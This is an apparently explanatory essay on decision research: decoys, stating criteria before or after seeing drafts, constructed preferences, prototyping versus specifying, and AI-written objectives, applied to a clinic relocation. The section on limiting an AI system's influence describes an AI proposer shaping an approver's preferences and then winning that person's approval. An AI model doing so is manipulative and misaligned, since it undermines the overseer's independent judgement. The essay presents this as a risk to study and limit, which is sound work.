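People can also prepare for a choice without writing any rules. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had students read about the possible levels of each attribute, such as canvas, nylon or rubber for a backpack's material, before they saw any options. Carlson and Bond expected people to react to each level ("I like nylon") without being asked, and to use these reactions when they later chose. The reactions would form before the choice, so its setting could not influence them.

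They tested this in three experiments, each with a different influence that shouldn't matter:

- **Pictures on the page:** students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one, on pages decorated with either dollar bills or clouds. Earlier research had found that pictures of money drew attention to price, and clouds to comfort.
- **Keeping or cancelling:** students imagined having booked two beach holidays, one average in every way and the other with very good and very bad features. Some circled the booking they would keep, and others the one they would cancel.
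- **A decoy:** students chose between two hotels, with or without a third that was worse than one of them.

A fourth experiment repeated the hotel choice, but had students list from memory the features that might influence them. The table shows the share who chose one of the options under each version of the influence:

| Experiment | Students analysed | Option | Without preparation | With preparation |
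|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpacks (dollar bills / clouds) | 68 | The cheaper one | 47% / 11% | 7% / 29% |
| Holidays (keep / cancel) | 204 | The average one | 64% / 44% | 64% / 60% |
| Hotels (no decoy / decoy) | 105 | The target | 55% / 79% | 82% / 75% |
| Hotels, own list (no decoy / decoy) | 169 | The target | 56% / 76% | 58% / 61% |

Without preparation, the irrelevant influence changed the result by at least 20 percentage points in every experiment. It made little difference to the choice of holiday, or to the choice of hotel in the fourth experiment, when participants had prepared.

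Carlson and Bond found the influence significant only in the unprepared students, but they tested the two groups separately. A direct comparison, calculated from the percentages, shows a clearly significant difference between the groups only for the backpacks, although the difference is in the same direction in all four experiments. In the backpack experiment, the prepared students leaned in the opposite direction from the pictures, which could be chance in groups this small.

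The list of levels can also influence choices. In the first hotel experiment, reading it raised the target's share from 55% to 82% without a decoy, a slightly larger increase than the decoy produced among students who hadn't read the list. That left the decoy little room to raise the share further. The fourth experiment doesn't have this problem, because making a list hardly changed the target's share when there was no decoy.

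That first hotel experiment also shows that stating criteria may not be enough. Before seeing the hotels, every student divided 100 points between location, pool and services by importance. Students who hadn't read the levels were still 24 percentage points more likely to choose the target when there was a decoy. A clinic manager who gives closure 60 points and cost 40 has likewise not said how many pounds it is worth to avoid a day of closure, so a decoy can still sway them.

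Knowing what the options could be like and having a view about them seems to help. The students who made their own lists could do this because they knew hotels. A manager who has never moved a clinic would first have to find out how long closures usually last, say 3 to 15 days, and think about what each length would mean for patients. A blank form headed "criteria" doesn't supply that knowledge. The manager should also get the range from somebody other than the proposer, who could make a 10-day closure look short by giving a range that runs up to 40.

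#### Reading the evidence in a favourite's favour

This preparation may also make the manager less likely to make excuses for B. People who lean towards one option tend to interpret new information as supporting it. Carlson and Pearo (2004), in *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components*, tested whether looking at attribute levels first would prevent this. According to Carlson and Bond, people who had examined the levels beforehand didn't distort their evaluations towards the leading option, while the others did. The first group also spent less time on attributes whose levels they had already seen, as one would expect if they had already formed a view.

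Carlson and Bond looked for the same sign in a follow-up with 89 students. The students took an average of 4.41 seconds to rate a level they had seen before and 4.55 seconds to rate a new one. The difference was statistically significant, but people also read familiar words faster, so it is weak evidence that the students had already judged those levels.

An older study suggests that preparation can bring what people say closer to what they later do. Wright and Kriewall (1980) surveyed school pupils and used the answers to predict which colleges they would apply to a year later. The predictions were more accurate for pupils who had first received a list of college features and some sample profiles, thought about their preferences, and made a practice choice. Predicting later applications is a better test than measuring resistance to a decoy, because someone can resist every decoy and still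 want the wrong thing. Carlson and Bond acknowledge that they can't say whether the prepared students' choices were better.

### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Someone who knows a field well may already know the range. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied five dietitians and five maths teachers, along with ten lay users who had previously had help from such professionals. Each person worked through three tasks for an AI system, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease:

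1. They read the task and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer.
2. They read three AI-written answers and spent about 15 minutes adding to their criteria or revising them.

The experts' early criteria drew on professional knowledge that wasn't in the task. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and worked out how large a daily calorie deficit would be acceptable. Lay users asked for clear ingredient lists, affordable food and simple language.

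The dietitians wrote about as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but on different subjects. These are averages per dietitian for some of the themes:

| Theme | Before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
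| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 |
| All 17 themes | 22.4 | 25.6 |

The last column counts only new and revised criteria, and a dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to ask again. So the fall from 2.6 to 0.6 doesn't mean that dietitians stopped caring about these questions. Szymanski and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the answers may have narrowed people's focus.

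The rise in criteria about wording is more informative. None of the dietitians had written one beforehand, and afterwards they averaged more than four. They probably cared all along whether patients could understand the advice, but assumed it would be clear until they read an answer that was hard to follow.

Other late criteria corrected errors that nobody could have listed in full in advance. Before reading any answers, dietitians had named some diets to avoid. When an answer recommended two others, the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. Similarly, a clinic manager could rule out weekend closures beforehand and then find that a builder proposes to store vaccines in an unrefrigerated van.

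But people also began to ask for features the answers already contained. After reading an answer that opened by saying a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that answers should say "right away" whether a food is ideal. Experts who had not mentioned layout started asking for bulleted lists. These may be good ideas, but they came from the AI system the experts were supposed to judge. A builder who includes a colourful day-by-day chart could likewise lead the manager to expect one and to mark down a better builder who didn't include one.

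The same people wrote both sets of criteria and had more time and a second attempt, so the study can't show how much the answers contributed. The business students who were warned and tried again added several objectives even without seeing any options. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether either set of criteria led to more reliable judgements.

They also had five AI models, all released in 2024 or earlier, write criteria with minimal instructions. The models mostly restated the task at first, and later described features of the answers. Unlike the people, they didn't add criteria about missing or mistaken content. None objected to the paleo diet. Newer models with better instructions may do more. Still, an approver who lets the proposer's AI system update the criteria after drafting risks getting criteria that the draft already meets.

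### The costs of deciding too early

Writing down reasons can make judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of expert tasters. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was about 0.55 for students who only tasted the jams, and about 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler argued that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their preferences to match, even if those reasons had little to do with how much they enjoyed the jam.

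In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others considered how every piece of information about every course affected them. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Students who weighed everything tended to see less difference between the courses. A manager who scores plans on 20 items could likewise end up rating every plan near the middle.

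Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, since a student may prefer a jam that experts dislike. McMackin and Slovic (2000) reproduced the effect when people judged advertisements, but found that giving reasons improved their estimates of factual quantities. Judging a timetable is more like estimating a quantity, and for predictions of that kind fixed rules usually do better than overall impressions. The jam experiment is more relevant to judging how it would feel to work in the new building, which a manager may sense on a visit but struggle to write down.

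The study is also an imperfect test of stating criteria first, because the students analysed their reasons while they were tasting. If people wrote their criteria before seeing any option, this problem could be worse, because they would have only words to go on, or milder, because they would not yet have a reaction to explain.

Another cost arises when people set limits before they know what is feasible. Suppose the manager values a closed day at £20,000 but, instead of writing down that rate, sets a maximum closure and picks the cheapest plan that meets it. Four plans exist, though the manager doesn't know this yet:

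| Plan | Price | Days closed | Full cost at £20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £200,000 | 10 | £400,000 |
| B | £300,000 | 4 | £380,000 |
| C | £500,000 | 3 | £560,000 |
| D | £240,000 | 5 | £340,000 |

D is the best plan by the manager's own values. A limit of 3 days leads to C, which is £220,000 worse, and a limit of 10 days leads to A, which is £60,000 worse. Only a limit from 5 to 9 days leads to D, and a manager who doesn't know that range has no particular reason to pick a limit within it. A rate avoids this problem because it lets a shorter closure justify a higher price.

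People who discover that their rule doesn't work have to change it, and the change can reintroduce favouritism. The chemical engineering committee had agreed to discuss every candidate who scored 5 in any of four areas, but there were too many to discuss in the time available. The chair then said that a 5 for a diversity statement shouldn't earn as much discussion as a 5 for research, although the rubric gave the areas equal weight. The committee needed some way to shorten the list, but it chose this one after seeing the candidates.

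### What a commitment can and cannot hold in place

A manager can still change their mind after writing down a rate, but the change is easier to notice. A manager who wrote £20,000 a day and now wants plan A would have to claim that a day is worth less than £16,667. They might have a good reason, such as learning that a nearby clinic can take urgent patients. If their only reason is that they got on well with A's builders, they and anyone else who has read the note have a chance to notice. This protection is strongest when the manager sets the rate without knowing which plan it will favour, understands what a day of closure involves, and still applies the rate when making the final choice.

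The same note can't show that the proposer left out a plan or that a timetable is too optimistic, although deciding beforehand whose evidence to trust may help with the timetable. If the manager forgot about patients' travel time, applying the written criteria faithfully could make the omission worse, because a score sheet that looks complete gives them less reason to look for anything else.

Committing to criteria in advance can even preserve a bias already in them. Culpepper and colleagues point out that scholars from minority groups receive less federal research funding in the United States, so a committee that scores everyone's grants accurately and consistently will still put those scholars at a disadvantage. A clinic manager who commits to minimising cancelled appointments could make a similar mistake, because cancellation figures leave out patients who have given up trying to get an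 appointment.

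## Procedures that move back and forth between goals and drafts

A clinic manager who sets a rate for closed days before seeing any drafts may not know what is possible, but if the manager waits for the drafts, the proposer may influence the rate. Some researchers accept that people will form preferences during a decision and ask how to help them do it well. This usually means stating some goals, looking at drafts, revising the goals and going back to the drafts.

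### Architects and archaeologists

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because it builds something new instead of uncovering what is already there. The result may be sound or unsound, so they describe faults that can arise while people construct a preference and offer guidelines for reducing them, which they call a "building code".

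The code's advice depends on whether the purpose is prediction or design. To predict a vote on a new park, a council should ask about it much as the ballot will, even if the ballot's wording is slanted, because the wording will affect the result. To design a park that residents will value, the council should help them form a view that depends less on the wording. A manager who has to live with the chosen plan needs the same kind of help.

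Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, had already used the same comparison and worked out a detailed method. They criticised contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Gregory and colleagues thought that people often care strongly about such things without having a sum of money in mind.

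One of their examples is a 1979 study in which people compared the harm that different kinds of death do to society with a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as its standard, and the second group judged it to be 0.89 times as serious. Taken literally, these answers put the loss at $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. People agreed about which deaths were worse, but their answers gave almost no information about the dollar value of the harm.

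Gregory and colleagues set five requirements for a defensible method:

- **Cover everything that matters.** Researchers should find out what the affected people care about before asking for any numbers.
- **Avoid refusals.** In one study of air quality, 35% of people refused to name a sum or answered zero, although their other answers showed that they valued cleaner air.
- **Leave out what is irrelevant.** Anger at a company may raise the sum people name for an oil spill, even where the law bases compensation only on the damage.
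- **Separate facts from values.** Experts can estimate how many fish will die, and the public can say how much that matters.
- **Ask the right question.** People may reasonably refuse to say what they would pay to clean up a company's pollution, because they think the company should pay.

To meet these requirements, they proposed four steps, illustrated by pollution in Lake Michigan:

1. An analyst meets three to ten groups with different interests, each of three to seven people. Together they build a list of what matters, such as scenery, health and fishing jobs, and attach a measure to each item. Scenery might include the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
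2. The groups score the possible levels of each measure from 0 to 100 and say how much each scale matters compared with the others. If they say that scale A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst checks that they accept A as eight times as important as C.
3. The analyst combines the weighted scores and converts the total into money, using an item whose price is known, such as a ton of commercial fish.
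4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which ones change the total most, and goes back to the groups about those.

Adding the scores works only if the value of one item doesn't depend on another. At the clinic, how bad a closed day would be depends on whether patients could use rooms nearby, so the manager would have to consider the two together.

One drawback of the method is that it relies on fewer than 100 people, while an ordinary survey might reach thousands. It also needs a skilled analyst, and different groups may arrive at different totals. Some people find it repugnant to put numbers on nature. Gregory and colleagues knew of no one who had used the method to value an environmental resource. They accepted that it would influence people's values, as every method does, but pointed out that it leaves a record others can examine.

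*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a small test of the building code. Two managers of oyster habitats learned the methods, practised on a familiar decision and then applied them to the real problem. Their weights appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give too much weight to the most important attribute. The test shows that the procedure is workable, but with only two people it provides little evidence of how reliably the procedure removes the effect.

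### When two fair procedures disagree

A written record can show that a procedure was careful, but two careful procedures may still give different answers. Suppose the clinic manager works through Gregory and colleagues' steps and arrives at £20,000 for a closed day, which favours plan B. Suppose also that a month earlier, an equally patient interviewer had led the manager to £14,000, which favours plan A. If neither procedure had an obvious fault, the building code doesn't determine which figure to use.

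The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious answer in 2009. They count one option as better for a person than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, however the choice is presented. By this test, B is better than the decoy B2 as long as the manager never picks B2 over B. But if the manager picks A in some settings and B in others, the test doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer disregard choices made under a misunderstanding, which might settle some cases. A manager who understood both procedures, however, would still have to choose a lease without a ranking from the test.

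The economist Robert Sugden objects to looking for a true preference beneath such conflicting choices. In a 2016 article, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that behavioural economists often picture a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors distort. They saw little psychological evidence for such an agent. Sugden prefers to ask whether people have the opportunity to get what they want, even if what they want changes. This suggests keeping rejected plans available for as long as possible, but it gives less guidance once the builders need an answer.

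#### Limits on an AI system's influence

An AI proposer that works with the manager for weeks could help form the preferences it then tries to satisfy. In their paper on constructive alignment, Kanwal and Tran argue that this leaves it unclear which preferences an AI system should serve. People's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values can conflict, and what people want can change after they work with the system.

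Kanwal and Tran discuss an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues, that a system should act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed it might rarely do anything else. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits instead:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values.
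- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person should not strongly wish that events had taken another course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make factual errors that affect the person's preferences any worse.
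- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Applying bounded influence means comparing the person's expected preferences with and without the system at each point in time. Suppose the clinic manager would have valued a closed day at £15,000 throughout a three-day discussion with colleagues. With an AI proposer, the figure is £16,000 on the first day, £18,000 on the second and £20,000 on the third. The differences are £1,000, £3,000 and £5,000, or £9,000 in total. This is within a limit of £10,000 on the total, but the third day's difference would exceed a daily limit of £4,000.

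In practice nobody can observe what the manager would have thought without the AI. The calculation also treats all influence alike. If the figure rose because the AI found that some patients would miss urgent treatment, the manager has learned something relevant, and a limit on the change would hinder that learning. Kanwal and Tran accept that someone has to choose the baseline and the limits, and that these choices involve value judgements. For a system that teaches, they suggest a human tutor as the comparison.

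Reflective endorsement is also weak by itself, because a system could change what the manager wants and then win the manager's approval as a result. Limiting the system's influence is partly a remedy for this. Kanwal and Tran present a framework but no experiment, so whether these limits would protect people is unknown.

### Software teams that built first

Software developers can state their criteria in a detailed specification before programming, or they can build a rough working version, called a prototype, and learn from it. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two approaches using seven student teams, which had ten weeks to build the same program for estimating software project costs. Four teams wrote specifications of what the program should do and how they would build it. The other three had to produce and try out a prototype by the halfway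 point.

Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, set these results beside those of two student teams that built a similar program in 1990 using both methods. The figures are averages per team, and the researchers in each experiment rated the quality of the programs from 0 to 10:

| | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Both (2 later teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
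| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and spent about 45% less time than the specifying teams. The total ratings were almost identical, at 18.23 and 18.17, but the specifying teams' programs did more and crashed less, while people found the prototyping teams' programs easier to use. The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs, whose parts were easier to put together.

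The difference in effort may not be entirely due to the method. The prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the specifying teams, and 18 months of experience with the programming language or a similar one, compared with 7. However, both groups produced about six lines of code per hour. The prototyping teams saved time mainly by writing smaller programs, which may be why their programs had fewer functions.

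The later teams scored higher on everything, but they also had better computers, fewer other courses and a personal interest in the experiment, which they had helped to design. They worked more than twice as many hours as the prototyping teams. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the absolute scores and look at how the ratings were distributed. Functionality and robustness averaged 2.1 points higher than the two measures of ease for the specifying teams, 1.0 point higher for the teams that did both, and 0.4 points lower for the prototyping teams. This is consistent with the idea that mixing the methods balances their strengths, but two teams are too few to establish it.

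These teams followed Boehm's spiral model, in which developers repeatedly set objectives and constraints, identify what is most uncertain, do some work to resolve it, and plan the next round. The uncertainty determines whether that work is a specification or a prototype. Under this model, the clinic manager would do a trial move of one room if unsure whether the builders can finish in 4 days, and would think more about patients if unsure what a closed day is worth.

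The students found the model useful but judged risks mostly by intuition and struggled to use it to manage their time. They sometimes had to start new cycles in parallel when problems came up. Mathiassen and colleagues suggest why going back and forth may be unavoidable. People simplify something to specify it, which creates uncertainty about whether the simplified version fits the real situation. Experimenting reduces that uncertainty but produces more information, which someone has to organise.

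The students both drafted and judged, so they didn't face a proposer with its own interests. The experiment is better evidence of what each method tends to overlook than of whether an approver would choose well.

### Examples chosen to bring out preferences

Drafts can remind people of unstated preferences, but only if the drafts differ in the right ways. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, built a housing search tool around this idea. Students said what they wanted, looked at offers, and responded with critiques such as "closer to the university". The tool added each critique to a list of preferences and searched again.

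The tool needs the whole list because, with only the latest critique, it can lead the user back to an option they already rejected. In one of the researchers' examples, a student looks at a furnished room and asks for something unfurnished. A tool that keeps only the latest critique offers an apartment 14 minutes from the university for 600 Swiss francs a month. The student asks for somewhere within 10 minutes, gets an apartment for 800 francs, asks for something cheaper, and is shown the 600-franc apartment again. The student never sees an unfurnished studio 5 minutes away, also for 600 francs, which a tool that kept all the critiques would have found. An approver who sends drafts back with one comment at a time can end up back at an earlier draft in the same way.

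The list still can't include preferences that never come to mind. A student who asks for low rent may see only cheap furnished rooms and never think about furniture. Viappiani and colleagues therefore mixed the best matches with suggestions, offers that would become the best match if the student had one more preference.

Suppose the student has mentioned only low rent. The two cheapest offers are furnished rooms, 17 and 32 minutes from the university. The studio costs more, but it would win if the student turned out to care enough about one of its other features. The tool assumes a 50% chance that the student has a preference about each feature not yet mentioned. If there is such a preference, it estimates the chance that it would favour the studio at 0.5 for the type of housing, 0.5 for furniture and 0.2 for distance. The probability that at least one preference would put the studio ahead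 is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49.

This is the highest figure for any offer in the example, so the tool suggests the studio.

Viappiani and colleagues put two versions of the tool online and recorded how 63 people looking for student housing used them. One version showed six matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. People who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to those they started with, compared with 0.64 for people who saw only matches. Both groups went through about three rounds of critiques.

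To measure accuracy, the researchers had 40 students use the tool under supervision and then read all of the roughly 200 offers in the database. A choice counted as accurate if the student still preferred it afterwards. Suggestions improved accuracy by up to 78%, with about the same effort. For example, if half of the students would have found their favourite without suggestions, a 78% improvement would raise that share to 89%.

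This is a better test than counting preferences, because it checks whether people stand by their choice when they know all the alternatives. The favourite they pick after reading 200 offers could still be a constructed preference, and presenting the offers differently might have produced another. But nobody with an interest in the result chose which offers to leave out.

The suggestions came from a tool that had the whole database and was not selling anything. A builder who knows ten ways to move the clinic could use the same method to find the draft most likely to reveal a forgotten objective, and then either show that draft or withhold it. Asking the builder for varied drafts may not be enough to reveal such objectives. In one simulation with randomly generated options, sets chosen for their diversity brought out 5% of hidden preferences, compared with about 70% for suggestions chosen by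 the researchers' method. The gap was much smaller with real housing offers. The simulated users always stated a preference when a suitable example appeared, which real people may not do.

### Objectives written by AI

An AI system can also suggest objectives directly. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, for objectives in six situations, such as evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity. Decision analysts had already published carefully developed objectives for each. Simon and Siebert rated the AI's lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities and had analysts who wrote the original papers review the ratings.

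Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, with median ratings of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The sets were much worse, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for being concise. Both lists for evacuating buildings had 20 objectives, but neither mentioned the risk to rescuers. Keeney, who had written the original paper on evacuation, said that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", though he would not have used either to compare plans.

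Overlapping goals can distort a decision. A clinic manager who gave closed days, cancelled appointments and idle staff each the same weight as cost would count much of the effect of closing three times.

Telling the model what makes a good set of objectives hardly helped. Only 15 of 54 ratings rose, and 6 fell. The model did better when the researchers gave it techniques for thinking of objectives and an expert's criticism of its first attempt. In the cybersecurity case, this cut the list to six objectives and raised the rating for avoiding redundancy from 2 to 5, while completeness rose only from 3 to 4. For decisions about new drugs, completeness fell from 5 to 4.5.

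Simon and Siebert found broadly the same pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, although Gemini produced shorter lists. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The distinction between a good objective and a good set of objectives is still useful for checking an AI's suggestions.

The researchers recommend that people write their own objectives before seeing the AI's, so that its list doesn't anchor them. People then merge the two lists, have the AI improve the wording of individual objectives, remove overlaps themselves, and check whether the result fits the decision. In a demonstration about military energy use, 9 human objectives and 12 from the AI were reduced to a final set of 6. The researchers made up the human list for the demonstration and did not test whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

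### The clinic decision worked through

The clinic manager could combine these methods. Before any drafts arrive, the manager lists objectives, reads a warning that people usually miss about half of theirs, and tries again, but the list still doesn't include travel time. Other clinics report that they closed for 3 to 15 days when they moved. The manager considers what closures in that range would mean for patients and decides that avoiding each day of closure is worth £20,000.

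The manager then asks for drafts from different starting points. The builder told to minimize the price sends plan A, and the one told to minimize the closure time sends plan C. A request for the cheapest move that reopens within a week produces plan D. Another builder, given no particular aim, sends B and B2. An AI system could draft all five in minutes, but drafts from a single model may omit the same things.

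At £20,000 a day, D is the best plan. But the manager reads in C's draft that its building is on a bus route, and realises that travel time matters. A and C don't lengthen patients' journeys. B, B2 and D all use a building that adds 10 minutes to each of 24,000 visits a year, which comes to 20,000 hours over a five-year lease.

The manager records that travel time is a new criterion, that C's draft prompted it, and that many patients don't drive. A colleague who hasn't seen the plans then puts the value of an hour of travel at £5, so that nobody can choose the figure to suit a favourite. The manager rescores every plan, including the rejected ones. In thousands of pounds:

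| Plan | Price | Closure | Total before travel | Extra travel | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 80 | 380 | 100 | 480 |
| B2 | 320 | 100 | 420 | 100 | 520 |
| C | 500 | 60 | 560 | 0 | 560 |
| D | 240 | 100 | 340 | 100 | 440 |

Plan A was third and is now first. If the manager had kept only the two leaders from the first round, D would have won, although A is now better by £40,000.

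The manager also checks how easily the result could change. If an hour of travel is worth *v* pounds, D costs £340,000 + 20,000*v*, so A is better if *v* is above 3. At £5 an hour, D would be better if the lease were shorter than three years, or if a closed day were worth more than £28,000. It is easier to investigate whether these conditions hold than to work out what every aspect of the move is worth.

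Finally, the manager removes B2. This can't affect the other totals, but it can affect the manager's overall impression. Suppose the manager still likes B best despite its score. The next day, the manager looks at the remaining four plans in a different order. If B has lost its appeal, B2 may have made it look better. A single change of mind is weak evidence, though, because people also switch for no clear reason, as many did in the original decoy experiment.

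If B still looks best, the manager may have a favourite, or may have noticed something the criteria leave out, such as a safer entrance. In the second case, the manager should write down the missing criterion and score every plan on it.

The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step | What researchers have found | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| List objectives twice before seeing drafts | Experiments: a warning and a second attempt brought out more objectives | That a fuller list leads to a better choice |
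| Learn the range of possible closures | Experiments: seeing the possible levels first reduced some effects of context on choices of products | That this also works for plans |
| Ask for drafts from different starting points | Experiments: suggestions chosen for unstated preferences made housing searches more accurate | That different instructions to builders would do the same |
| Add criteria and record why | Observation: people add criteria as they judge outputs | That a written reason discourages excuses |
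| Rescore every plan | Experiments and reviews: fixed rules usually predict outcomes better than overall impressions | That a rule also captures what a person values |
| Remove the decoy and choose again | Experiments: decoys can shift choices, especially between options described by numbers | That the later choice is the better one |

Researchers tested these steps separately, often with students, so the claim that they work well together is also an inference. The later steps could undo the earlier ones, for instance if a manager kept adding criteria until a favourite plan won. Setting new weights without reference to the plans and applying every new criterion to all of them both make this harder.

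The full procedure would take the manager several days, which is reasonable for a five-year lease. A programmer who approves an AI system's plans many times a day couldn't do all this, and many of the plans are easy to reverse. It would take only a few minutes to write two or three requirements before opening the draft, and to ask for an alternative when a mistake would be serious.
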